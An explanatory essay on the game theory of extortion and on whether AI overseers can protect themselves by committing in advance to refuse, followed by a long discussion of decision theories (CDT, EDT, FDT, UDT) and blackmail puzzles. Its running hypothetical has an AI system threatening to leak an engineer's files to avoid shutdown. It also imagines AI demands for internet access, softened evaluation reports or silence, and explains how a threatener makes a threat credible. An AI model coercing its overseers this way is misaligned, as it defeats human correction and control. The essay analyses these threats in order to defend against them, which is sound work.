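# Refusing to yield to extortion: can those who oversee AI protect themselves by committing in advance?

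## Extortion as a game between a threatener and a target

Extortion is demanding a concession by threatening harm that the threatener would have no reason to cause if it could not win a concession. The target must decide whether to give in, and the concession can be money, an action, or a decision to leave something alone. Economists have studied such threats since the 1950s with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. An early finding was that a target can sometimes protect itself by giving up the ability to give in. People who oversee AI systems might want that kind of protection.

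Suppose an engineer is about to shut down an AI system that has found damaging files about the engineer. The system threatens to release them unless the engineer leaves it running. AI models have made threats of roughly this kind in staged tests. As a game, this has at most three moves. The system threatens or stays silent. If it threatens, the engineer yields or refuses. If the engineer refuses, the system carries out the threat or drops it.

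| What happens | Threatener (AI system) | Target (engineer) |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat; target yields | +5 | −2 |
| Threat; target refuses; threatener drops it | −1 | 0 |
| Threat; target refuses; threatener carries it out | −2 | −10 |

Zero represents the outcome without a threat, in which the engineer shuts the system down and the files stay private. The other numbers are invented, and only their order and rough size matter. Dropping a threat leaves the system slightly worse off than never making one, because it has shown its overseers what it is prepared to do. Carrying out the threat leaves it worse off still, for example because the developer restricts its other running copies.

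The essay *Extortion and trade negotiations* draws the same game as a tree and lists the conditions that make it extortion, all of which hold in the table. The threatener likes the target's surrender best. The target likes surrender less than the default. Carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off than dropping it or never making it. It also leaves the target worse off than the default, which separates extortion from haggling, where each side also threatens to walk away but doing so only returns both to the default.

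### Solving the game

Game theorists solve a game like this by starting from the last move. Once the engineer has refused, the system loses 1 if it drops the threat and 2 if it carries it out, so it drops the threat. An engineer who can work this out refuses, knowing that nothing will be lost by refusing. A system that can predict the refusal never sends the message, so nobody needs a policy. In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) reached the same result with a formal model, which showed that a threat extracts no money if the threatener would lose by carrying it out and cannot bind itself beforehand.

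Extortion does happen, so some assumption behind this solution must be wrong, and often it is the assumption that the threatener still has a choice at the last move. Schelling (1956) pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a threatener of this kind has no incentive to carry out the threat, before the event or after, but does have an incentive to *bind* itself to carry it out, because the threat alone wins the concession. Suppose the system has set the files to go out at noon unless the engineer cancels the shutdown, and has left itself no way to call them back. This removes the third row of the table. The system has made a precommitment, which is a step taken in advance that removes a later choice or attaches a penalty to it. The precommitment gives the threat credibility, which is the degree to which the other side believes that whoever makes a threat (or a refusal) will follow through.

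An engineer who waits until the message arrives to decide will yield, because yielding has a payoff of −2 and refusing has a payoff of −10. The system predicts this, so it makes the threat, which gives it a payoff of +5 instead of 0.

The engineer can also be precommitted, and earlier than the system. Suppose that before any threat, the company changes the controls so that no single engineer can cancel a scheduled shutdown, and the system knows this. A threat can now end only in the bottom row, where the system gets −2. It gets 0 if it sends no threat, so it sends none. The engineer also gets 0, which is 2 more than an engineer who could still cancel the shutdown would get, despite having one fewer option.

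Part of the explanation is a difference between threats and promises that Slantchev (2014) stresses in *National Security Strategy*. Someone who makes a promise gives something up when it works, whereas someone who makes a threat does so when it fails, so threatening a target that is sure to refuse only hurts the threatener. Slantchev also illustrates the value of commitment with numbers, using a crisis between two equals. If both sides escalate, each loses 5. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1, and if neither does, nothing changes. If neither can commit in advance, then in the solution Slantchev finds most plausible, each escalates a fifth of the time and loses 0.2 on average. A side that can visibly make it impossible for itself to back down gains the full 1.

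Few real threats are as certain to be carried out as one on a timer. If the engineer thinks the files will go out after a refusal with probability *p*, refusing loses 10*p* on average and yielding loses 2. An engineer who is free to choose therefore yields whenever *p* is above one in five, so a threat can work even when the engineer thinks it will probably not be carried out. An engineer who cannot yield is safe at any value of *p*, because making a threat that the engineer is sure to refuse gives the system a payoff between −1 and −2.

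Schelling insists that the target must show obstinacy before the threatener commits itself, since leaving town does no good once the messenger has arrived. If the engineer's company changes the controls after the system has set its timer, neither side can back down and both end up in the bottom row. The essay gives the example of police officers, who carry numbered tickets that they cannot erase. An officer who writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver can't be threatened into withdrawing the ticket. Similarly, some trucks carried signs announcing that the driver had no control over the alarm and lock. Schelling thinks it is better still to act before anyone can make a threat, which for the engineer means shutting the system down before it learns of the plan.

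Some decision theorists hold that a target can get the same protection without a lock or rule, merely by being the sort of agent that refuses. The analysis so far does not assume they are right, because the engineer in the example physically cannot give in.

### What the result assumes

The threatener has to know about the policy. A system that does not know about the new controls, or thinks they are a bluff, expects the engineer to yield and sends the threat, and the engineer takes the full −10. A secret precommitment is therefore worse than none. The plot of *Dr. Strangelove*, a film Slantchev recommends to students, depends on this mistake. The Soviet Union builds a doomsday device that nobody can switch off and does not tell the Americans.

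The threatener's behaviour must also respond to how things turn out for it. If a system made threats only because it was imitating text it had learned from, learning that threats fail would not stop it. Even a threatener that weighs outcomes must have something to lose. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to make threats less attractive, argues that extortion works well only when the threatener can gain a lot relative to what it risks, the target can gain little by refusing relative to what it might lose, and the harm falls much more heavily on the target than on the threatener. In its example, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and can press a button that destroys $10,000 of his money at a cost to herself of $500, so the harm to him is twenty times her cost. If Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and is certain to press it in return, the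 ratio falls to 4.4 and Alice has five times as much to lose.

A policy of refusal takes away what Alice would gain from a threat, but it doesn't leave her any worse off for trying. An AI system that already faces shutdown may have very little to lose, and if a failed threat wouldn't make its situation worse, it has no particular reason not to try.

The harm itself must also be worth nothing to the threatener. If the −2 in the bottom row were +1, perhaps because the system gains from seeing the engineer disgraced, the system would release the files whatever the engineer's policy. This is no longer strictly extortion, but a target who receives the message may not be able to tell the difference. Shavell and Spier found that such a threatener is hard to buy off. Over a fixed number of rounds, the victim pays nothing and suffers the harm. If the game has no fixed end, the victim can hold off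 the harm with a stream of payments, because the threatener keeps waiting for the next one. An engineer who is bound not to pay has given up that option.

Reputation can make this condition less clear-cut. A threatener who expects to make more threats may gain from carrying one out, since people will believe the next. Reputation matters for the target too. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost much more than $10,000 if it encourages others to try.

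A richer model gives the same answer. *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) describes a game that the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1976. A kidnapper demands a ransom *D*, the family offers some amount *C* up to *D*, and the kidnapper releases or kills the hostage. Working backwards, Selten found that the kidnapper never gains by killing. The threat has force because there is a small chance that the kidnapper kills irrationally. Selten set this chance at *a*(1 − *C*/*D*), so it equals *a* if the family offers nothing and falls to zero if the family pays in full. If *W* is the family's loss from the hostage's death and *q* is the chance that the police catch the kidnapper, the kidnapper's best demand is *aW*/((1 + *a*)(1 − *q*)), and the family pays all of it. With *a* at one quarter and *q* close to zero, the demand is about a fifth of *W*.

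In Selten's model, the family decides what to offer after hearing the kidnapper's demand. If the family instead commits in advance to offering nothing, and the other payoffs stay the same, the kidnapper loses on average whatever the demand, so a kidnapper who knows this will not attempt the kidnapping.

### Ellsberg's four ways to make a threat believable

A threatener has to make the target believe a threat that would hurt the threatener to carry out. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), first given as a public lecture in 1959, addresses this problem. It uses "blackmail" for any coercion by threat, including nuclear deterrence, and sets out the encounter as a matrix in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. The table above omits one of the four combinations, in which the victim complies and the threatener punishes anyway. This can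 happen with stolen files, since a system that keeps a copy can still use it later.

Ellsberg listed four techniques a threatener can use. It can bind itself irrevocably, as the AI system did with its timer. It can put up a forfeit, something it loses if it backs down. It can leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do. Or it can appear irrational, or be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was. Ellsberg did not claim that these techniques guarantee success. Each side's payoffs can only be estimated subjectively, so he concluded that successful blackmail is an art, outside the scope of logic.

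An AI system whose goals its engineers cannot read can, with almost no effort, leave them uncertain whether carrying out a threat would be rational for it. The engineers do not know the system's payoffs, and a one-in-five chance that those payoffs favor carrying out the threat is enough for the threat to work.

Ellsberg discussed apparent madness in a companion lecture later that month. McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, distinguishes two kinds of madness in that lecture. The target may believe that the blackmailer has unusual payoffs and pursues them quite consistently, or that he is simply unpredictable, so that "this blackmailer is at least 1% likely to do anything". A 1% chance would not persuade the engineer in the example to give in, but it is enough whenever the threatened harm is more than a hundred times as bad as giving in, as a nuclear war easily would be.

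There is less historical support for the madman theory. McManus cites research by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that Nixon, Khrushchev and the North Korean leadership all failed to persuade opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats. McManus's own statistical work suggests that a reputation for madness rarely helps in a crisis. McManus argues that it does seem to help if opponents think a leader has extreme preferences about one issue but is otherwise normal. Worryingly, an AI system would fit that description if its overseers believed it was reasonable about everything except its own shutdown. Ellsberg told McManus that the theory was a warning about how America's adversaries might behave, not a recommendation to American leaders.

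Some of Ellsberg's best examples are bank robberies. In one, which Carter (2011) retells in *The GOP*, a robber with a hand grenade demanded $5,000 and the teller handed it over. The robber then saw that there was more money and demanded the rest, and the teller refused. The threat was the same, but complying now meant giving up more money, and the teller did not believe in the grenade enough to do that. Similarly, if the engineer in the table would lose 6 instead of 2 by yielding, the engineer would refuse unless *p* were above three in five.

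### Overseers and what a threatener could want from them

An overseer is a person or institution with the power to monitor, correct, restrict or shut down an AI system. Examples include an engineer who can switch the system off, a laboratory's safety board and a government regulator.

Besides continued operation, a threatener could demand access from such people. *Factors of extortion scenarios* imagines a system that tells an engineer named Bob to connect it to the internet, and threatens to kill him if it takes over the world some other way. According to the essay, the system probably couldn't make this threat credible, since it would have no reason to bother with Bob after taking over, but most people would probably still give in without preparation. A threatener could also demand a favourable report from an evaluator whose findings determine whether a company releases a model, or silence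 from someone who has noticed misbehaviour and not yet told anyone.

Some of these concessions are harder to guard against than others because they are harder to detect. Cancelling a shutdown leaves a trace, but softening a report or staying silent may not. Schelling observed that people can stake their reputation on standing firm only if others can see whether they did. An evaluator who announces a policy of never yielding may lose nothing by yielding in secret, so a system that understands this has little reason to believe the announcement.

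The −2 in the table counts only the engineer's own loss from leaving the system running. It leaves out the harm to everybody else, which, if the system is dangerous, could be far greater than the harm the files would do to one person's career. Bank tellers were in a similar position. In InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), the economist Tim Harford describes an elderly woman who put a glass on the counter in December 1958 and passed over a note saying that it held acid. The teller gave her a bagful of money. When the police arrested her during a second robbery, the glass turned out to hold tap water. Throwing acid would have gained her nothing except a longer sentence, so a cool-headed teller might have refused, but that would have meant risking injury to protect the bank's money. Banks responded by installing locks, alarms and other systems that their staff could not override.

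## The argument that an agent known to refuse is not threatened

An engineer who can no longer cancel a shutdown is safe from threats because the engineer has nothing left to decide. Most targets could still give in, and the threatener knows it. Can such a target get the same protection just by being someone who would refuse? The usual answer in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, is no, because yielding is still the better option for the target once the threat has been made. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI, have argued that this answer gets rationality wrong.

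### A threat that depends on a prediction

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an AI system that has grown rich trading on the stock market. A researcher gets hold of its source code, and so can predict perfectly what it will do. The researcher has also written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the system can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million within that time. The researcher hates risk, so will release the virus only if quite sure that the system will pay. They call this Counterfactual Blackmail. The name fits because what happens to the system depends on what it would do if the demand came, whether or not it ever comes.

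*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a later version called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her target. She writes a program that sends the target a letter and then publishes the information, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the target perfectly and runs the program only if she foresees that the target will pay.

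This blackmailer has given up her choice at the last move, just as the AI system did when it set a timer on the engineer's files. The system used the payoffs to predict what any sensible engineer would do, whereas the blackmailer looks at how this particular target makes decisions. A target who gets no letter loses nothing, one who gets it and pays loses $1,000, and one who gets it and refuses loses $1,000,000. Because the predictions are perfect, nobody loses the $1,000,000.

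### Paying once the letter has arrived

Yudkowsky and Soares follow three characters through the case. Carl follows causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, given everything already fixed. Soares and Fallenstein describe it as the standard theory in academic work. One way to make it exact, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is to draw a graph with arrows running from causes to effects. To score an act, Carl cuts the arrows that lead into it, sets the act by hand, and follows the arrows that lead out. The blackmailer's prediction and the running program both come before his decision in the graph, so they stay the same whichever act he considers. Paying then costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so Carl pays.

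Eve follows evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen. She doesn't ask what her act would cause. She asks what she should expect, given everything she has seen and the further fact that she pays, or that she refuses. She has seen the letter, so learning that she had paid would mean a loss of $1,000 and learning that she had refused would mean a loss of $1,000,000. Eve pays too. (Strictly, if the predictor is perfect, a letter followed by a refusal has probability zero and Eve can't score it at all. Allowing the blackmailer a minute chance of error removes the difficulty, and she still pays.)

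Carl and Eve are famous for disagreeing about another case with a predictor, Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the closed one, and a reliable predictor has already put the million in the closed box if she foresaw that the agent would take only that one. Eve takes the closed box alone, since doing so is excellent evidence that it is full. Carl takes both, since nothing he does now can change what is inside. If both boxes are transparent, though, Eve can see the million and joins Carl in taking everything. The letter in Mechanical Blackmail does the same thing to her. Her decision would have been evidence about the prediction, but she already knows what the prediction was. (They part again over XOR blackmail, in which the letter carries no threat.)

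The blackmailer can follow this reasoning, so she sends the letter to Carl and Eve, and each loses $1,000 that a refuser would have kept. Both understand the situation. Carl knows that refusers don't get letters, but he sees no way to use that knowledge once he has received one.

Game theory contains the same tension. In the engineer's case, suppose the engineer would refuse and the system, knowing this, sends no threat. Neither could do better by changing its plan alone, since a threat would only hurt the system and the engineer loses nothing by being ready to refuse while no threat comes, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists usually discard this equilibrium because it depends on the engineer refusing a threat, which the engineer would not want to do if one came. Selten, who also created the kidnapping model, introduced the stricter requirement that every planned move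 must still be worth making when its turn arrives. Defenders of refusal in effect question why a plan should have to meet that requirement.

### Refusing with the letter in hand

Fiona follows functional decision theory (FDT), the view that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two pocket calculators that both return 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither influences the other. If that sum had a different answer, both calculators would show it. The blackmailer's model of Fiona resembles the second calculator. The blackmailer uses it to work out what Fiona's decision procedure outputs when a letter comes, and Fiona works out the same thing when she reads the letter.

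Fiona therefore reasons that if her procedure outputs "pay" when she receives a letter, then the blackmailer's model also output "pay", the blackmailer ran the program, and she loses $1,000. If her procedure outputs "refuse", then the model also output "refuse", the blackmailer never ran the program, and she loses nothing. Losing nothing is better, so she refuses.

Carl uses an observation to rule out every world that conflicts with it, so after the letter arrives he considers only worlds with a letter in them. Fiona uses it to identify the question she has to answer, which is what her procedure should yield *given a letter*. She still counts worlds where that answer kept the letter from coming, so it can look as if she has forgotten the letter she is holding. She counts them because she thinks it makes no sense to imagine her answer changing while an accurate prediction of it stays the same,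 not because she believes that a signal travels back in time to the blackmailer.

A perfect predictor never sends Fiona the letter, so she never has to act on her refusal. A predictor who makes mistakes will sometimes send her one anyway, and she then loses the full $1,000,000. If such mistakes are frequent enough, FDT favours paying.

Yudkowsky and Soares support her choice partly with an argument about precommitment. Carl and Eve, if warned in advance, would both pay to bind themselves to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Binding takes foresight and often money, and nobody can foresee every threat, so an agent who doesn't need to bind itself has an advantage. They add that a sound theory should endorse its own use, whereas Carl would stop reasoning causally in cases like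 this if he could rewrite himself before the blackmailer studied him. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this and hold that a rational person may want one thing beforehand and another when the time comes.

Even if it is rational to bind yourself, I don't think it follows from that alone that it is rational to behave as though you were bound. Taking a sleeping pill before a long flight may be rational, but that doesn't make falling asleep a rational *choice* for someone who forgot the pill. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to see this, since they say the argument gets its force from a further claim, that agents like Fiona end up better off.

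### Choosing a policy before seeing anything

The idea is older than FDT. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed it in 2009 in the LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. It became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), the view that one should follow the policy that looked best before any observation, even after the observation has come in. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which knows its own source code, receives a string *X* containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output *Y*. Dai proposes asking what follows if the algorithm returns *Y* on input *X* in every program that runs it or anything logically equivalent to it, and treating the physical universe as one such program.

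The algorithm never discards the worlds that conflict with *X*. In Dai's example, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays $10,000, but only to an agent who would have handed over the $100 on heads. An agent who sees heads and then considers only the heads worlds keeps the $100. Dai's algorithm still gives the tails world a weight of one half, so it hands over the $100, since doing so is worth $4,950 on average.

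In early 2010 Dai revised the theory so that the algorithm chooses a whole policy at once, meaning a complete list of what to do on each possible input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the result as a formula. For each policy *f*, the algorithm computes

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) *U*(*E*),

where the sum runs over the possible histories *E* of the world, *U*(*E*) is the value of a history, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is how likely that history is if the algorithm follows *f*. It picks the policy with the highest score, and when an input arrives it simply looks up the answer.

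In Mechanical Blackmail, only two policies matter. Paying if a letter comes leads to a letter and a payment, for a score of −$1,000, while refusing if a letter comes leads to no letter and a score of 0. The algorithm chooses to refuse before it observes anything, and it has no reason to recalculate if a letter arrives. If the engineer with the damaging files faced a system that could predict the engineer perfectly, yielding would score −2 and refusing would score 0.

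Soares and Fallenstein point out that, judged from the starting point, choosing policies can't do worse than choosing acts one at a time, since one available policy is to respond to each observation exactly as Carl would. They also show that this step alone changes the answer in Counterfactual Blackmail. A causal reasoner who scored policies as of a time before the theft of the source code would also refuse.

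| Theory | What the agent asks | With the letter in hand | If offered a binding refusal beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Which act has the best effects from here? | Pays | Accepts, if the prediction is still to come |
| EDT | Which act would be the best news? | Pays | Accepts |
| FDT | Which output of my decision procedure is best, counting predictions of it? | Refuses | Has no need of it |
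| UDT | Which policy looked best before I saw anything? | Refuses | Has no need of it |

### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, describes a blackmail case in *On Functional Decision Theory*. The victim has done something that would ruin them if it came out, and a single payment of $1 will keep it quiet. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people, though not infallible. The victim is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing would deter nobody in future. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. People who refuse may well receive fewer threats, but this victim has already received one and can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

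He admits that this proves nothing to someone who doesn't share the intuition. The example is useful mainly because it removes reputation and future threats, the usual reasons to refuse. Carl cares about those too, and would refuse as readily as Fiona if enough future blackmailers were watching. Evidence that a reputation for refusing is beneficial therefore doesn't favour FDT over CDT. The two theories disagree only about whether a prediction someone has already made gives the target a reason to refuse.

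In the comments below Schwarz's essay, one reader argued in 2019 that if the predictor is perfect, it is logically impossible for the refuser to be ruined, and nobody should judge a theory by impossible cases. Schwarz replied that he had fallible predictors in mind. Another reader objected in 2022 that FDT doesn't always require refusing to pay the dollar, since a blackmailer who sends some letters regardless of the target's character gives Fiona a reason to pay small demands. Schwarz agreed, but pointed out that FDT still requires refusal if the blackmailer is sufficiently reliable. That seems right, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

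A stranger reply is that a person holding the letter can't be sure of being the real target. The letter may exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, where refusing prevents the real letter from being sent. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real. If predicting someone did involve running a conscious copy of them, the reply would have some force, but it would no longer count against CDT. The copy's refusal would *cause* the blackmailer to hold back, so CDT could give a reason to refuse to someone who might be the copy and cares about the original.

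Schwarz also disputes that refusers do better. The essay *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* identifies that observation as the original motivation for FDT. Among people who have received the letter in Mechanical Blackmail, those who pay end up $999,000 richer than those who refuse. Refusers do better only if the comparison includes the letters they never received. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should include them. He doesn't accept this as the test of a rational choice, and prefers to ask which theory gives better results across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them.

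Even the engineer's comparison depends on which other agents the agent will meet. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz imagines a demon who puts a million dollars in a closed box only for people who would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both of the demon's boxes, but people with Carl's disposition leave with $1,001,000 and people with Fiona's leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares had tried to exclude such cases by claiming success only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. The demon's problem is not fair in this sense, because he rewards behaviour in a different problem. But Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no formal definition of fairness, and Schwarz sees no relevant difference between this demon and Newcomb's predictor.

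One commenter answers that many people trust those they expect to honour that trust, while demons of the other kind are rare. This is the right sort of answer for extortion, because whether refusers do better depends on which kind of threatener they meet, a question of fact that decision theory can't settle. Refusers do better where threateners choose victims by how likely they are to give in, but worse where threateners attack known refusers to make an example of them or ignore the victim's character.

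Finally, Schwarz argues that building an agent who refuses requires no new theory, only a change in what the agent wants. Someone proud enough to prefer being ruined along with the blackmailer to submitting would refuse on purely causal grounds. Suppose Carl were in the engineer's place and yielding felt like −11 to him instead of −2. He would let the files go out, at −10, and a system that predicted this would not threaten him. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have protected people in this way.

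A reader objected that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategy for reaching them. The threatener has no reason to care about the difference, since neither a proud refusal nor a calculated one brings in any money, but the target does. Fiona refuses because the threat depended on a prediction of what she would do, and she would pay someone who threatens everybody indiscriminately. A proud target refuses that person too, and suffers harm that refusing could not have prevented.

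### Supposing that a procedure outputs what it does not

FDT also has a technical gap, which its inventors acknowledge. If Fiona's procedure yields "refuse" when a letter comes, that is a mathematical fact, like the sum on the calculators. To compare her options, she must also work out what would be true if it yielded "pay". But that is mathematically impossible, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from an impossible supposition.

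The difficulty is that in ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein show the effect with a version of UDT that searches for proofs. It goes through the possible outcomes of the blackmail from best to worst (0, −100 and −150, in millions of dollars). For each one, it looks for an arithmetic proof that a given policy leads to that outcome. When the agent evaluates itself, the search works. It finds a proof that refusing leads to 0, and the agent refuses.

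The same search can give the wrong answer when it is used to find the best policy for a trivial program that always refuses. One can prove in arithmetic that this program doesn't pay, so the statement "if it pays, the outcome is 0" is also provable, because its first half is false. If the search considers paying first, it returns paying as the best policy. An agent searching for its own best policy avoids this error, because a proof that it will not choose some policy would lead it to choose that policy, which is a contradiction. The method still needs an idealized computer that can determine whether any proof exists, and it fails when outcomes depend on chance.

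Yudkowsky and Soares regard the problem as technical. They note that mathematicians have no trouble reasoning about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. Until the problem is solved, they give Fiona an already drawn graph of everything that depends on her procedure. The graph is easy to draw for Mechanical Blackmail because the story stipulates a perfect predictor. There is no agreed method for drawing it when a real extortionist has a rough idea of the target's character.

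Schwarz wonders why FDT was made so complicated. Fiona could instead suppose that *she* is the kind of agent who pays, which is an ordinary possibility and doesn't require her to suppose anything mathematically false. He notes that the philosophers Justin Fisher and David Gauthier had already proposed theories based on an agent's dispositions. The deterrence argument seems to need nothing more, since a blackmailer cares about what this target would do, not what FDT implies for everyone who follows it.

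Dai has grown more cautious too. In a later post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he writes that he is "really not sure" whether UDT is on the right track, and he lists several open problems, including the problem of impossible suppositions. Another directly concerns human targets. UDT assumes an agent that can read its own source code and so work out how its decisions relate to other agents' predictions. People can't do that, and Dai doesn't know how they should reason about such connections.

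### Binding oneself in time

An overseer can commit to refusing before the debate is settled, because both sides agree that this is the right thing to do before a threat. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to taking one box before Newcomb's predictor makes her prediction should do so, and the same reasoning applies to refusing a blackmailer. Soares and Fallenstein observe that CDT favours paying once the virus is out, but also favours building agents that refuse. If Carl knew that the blackmailer was about to study him, he would pay up to $1,000 for a lock that made it impossible to pay the blackmailer.

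They differ over how to describe what happens afterwards. For Schwarz, a person who has bound himself makes no decision when the letter comes. He carries out the plan like an automaton, and the rational choice was the earlier one. This suggests reading FDT as a theory of commitment, which would avoid much of the quarrel. On this reading, a person resolves once, now, to act in every future case as he would have wanted to bind himself to act. FDT describes what the resolution covers, and nobody has to claim that refusing is the best choice for someone who has only just opened the letter. Schwarz discusses this kind of resolution as pre-emptive binding, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn endorses for Newcomb's problem. Schwarz doubts that it is beneficial in general, because of demons like the one he invented. In practice, the resolution also protects only people who can keep it, and only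 their own character stops them from breaking it.

Soares and Fallenstein show a limit to this agreement with a variant called Retro Blackmail. The researcher copied the trading system's source code some time ago and will use that old copy to predict whether the system pays. The system learns of this and has a chance to rewrite itself so that it can't pay. Under UDT it should, because the old copy reasons the same way and would also have chosen the rewrite, and the researcher will foresee this. A causal reasoner sees no benefit in the rewrite, because nothing it does now can affect the old copy. If the virus comes anyway, being unable to pay will raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million, so it might even spend $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

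For a causal reasoner, then, binding is worth its drawbacks only if it can still change what the threatener expects. An AI system's beliefs about a company may come from documents written before the company stopped letting its engineers cancel shutdowns. Once the system learns of the change and believes it, the new rule can affect the system's decision in the ordinary causal way, and Carl and Fiona can both support the rule.

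The dispute therefore matters only for someone who is threatened before making a binding commitment. In that position, an engineer who reasons like Carl will cancel the shutdown, while one who reasons like Fiona will refuse, provided that the system made the threat because it predicted how this engineer would decide. A laboratory would be unwise to rely on its engineers reasoning like Fiona. Many people, like Schwarz, find it obvious that the victim should pay the dollar, and an AI system that has learned from human writing has good reason to expect that an engineer who can still yield will do so.

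## XOR blackmail, a demand that carries no threat

In Mechanical Blackmail, Carl (who follows causal decision theory) and Eve (evidential decision theory) pay, while Fiona (functional decision theory) refuses. In XOR blackmail, another puzzle by the same researchers, Carl also refuses and only Eve pays. The name comes from the logician's "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two statements is true.

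As Yudkowsky and Soares tell it, a woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. She also predicts, without error, what the owner would do on receiving a letter that asks for $1,000. She sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

- the house has no termites, and the owner will pay;
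- the house has termites, and the owner will not pay.

In the letter she explains this rule but doesn't say which of the two statements is true. The owner rightly believes her. Should the owner pay?

Soares and Fallenstein published an earlier version, Evidential Blackmail, about an AI system that trades on the stock market. The system estimates a 0.4% chance that a scandal will force out the head of a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, predicts how the system would respond, and uses the same rule to decide whether to ask it for $100 million. The researcher has no influence over the scandal, just as the predictor has none over the termites.

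### The four possible worlds

There may or may not be a scandal, and a letter may or may not come, so there are four combinations. The system's policy determines which two can occur.

| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if a letter comes | Letter; loses $100 million | No letter; loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse if a letter comes | No letter; loses nothing | Letter; loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

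A system that pays loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal, an average of $99.6 million. The risk of a scandal adds an average of $0.6 million. A system that refuses loses only the $0.6 million. In general, if the chance of the bad event is *t* and the demand is *D*, a policy of paying costs an average of (1 − *t*)*D* more than a policy of refusing. The size of the bad event doesn't appear in this formula because paying doesn't prevent it.

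In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an edited email exchange from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares goes through the four worlds with an unnamed correspondent. The correspondent suspected a trick, because anyone who gets the letter and pays must have a sound house, so paying seems to change whether there are termites. Soares replied that the reader controls only whether the letter comes, not whether there are termites. Someone who pays is spending $1,000 to make the letter arrive in the worlds without termites instead of the worlds with them.

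### Why Eve pays

When Eve receives the letter, she pays, because she reasons that paying means there is no scandal and she loses $100 million, while refusing means there is one and she loses $150 million.

She no longer takes the 0.4% chance of a scandal into account. Before the letter, her expected loss from a scandal was $0.6 million, and an insurer could have covered the whole risk for slightly more. Now she will pay any sum below $150 million, even though the payment doesn't insure her against anything. A researcher who understands this can collect from her almost every time.

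Soares thinks the puzzle still works if the predictor is right 99% of the time, and probably even at 51%, provided that the termites cost far more than the payment. A calculation supports this. Suppose that one house in ten has termites and the predictor is right 51% of the time about both payers and refusers. An owner who gets the letter then has a 9.6% chance of termites if she pays and a 10.4% chance if she refuses. That small difference in the chance of losing $1,000,000 is worth about $7,200 to Eve, so she pays the $1,000. In the stock-trading version, however, Eve pays only if the researcher is right at least 99.8% of the time, because a scandal is so unlikely and the demand is two-thirds of the possible loss.

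The philosopher David Lewis thought evidential decision theory encouraged this kind of behaviour, which he called "an irrational policy of managing the news". *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) treats XOR blackmail as a decisive example of it. Once the demand has arrived, payment is a good sign that the house is sound, but termites are exactly as common among people who would pay as among people who wouldn't.

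### Two attempts to repair Eve's reasoning

Philosophers had already worked out defences against Lewis's old complaint. They used to argue about the smoking lesion problem, set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. Eve won't smoke, because smoking would be a sign that she has the lesion.

Ellery Eells answered that the lesion can affect her choice only through her desires, which she can feel. Once she notices the craving, she has already had her bad news, and lighting a cigarette adds nothing to it. Philosophers call this the tickle defence (the craving is the tickle). It doesn't help with the letter, because the predictor's rule connects the termites to what the owner *does*, and no feeling Eve could notice beforehand breaks that connection. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that she would pay even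 if she knew her own mind perfectly. Soares and Levinstein prefer the termites to the lesion for this reason, and because the lesion problem needs an agent who doesn't know what she wants.

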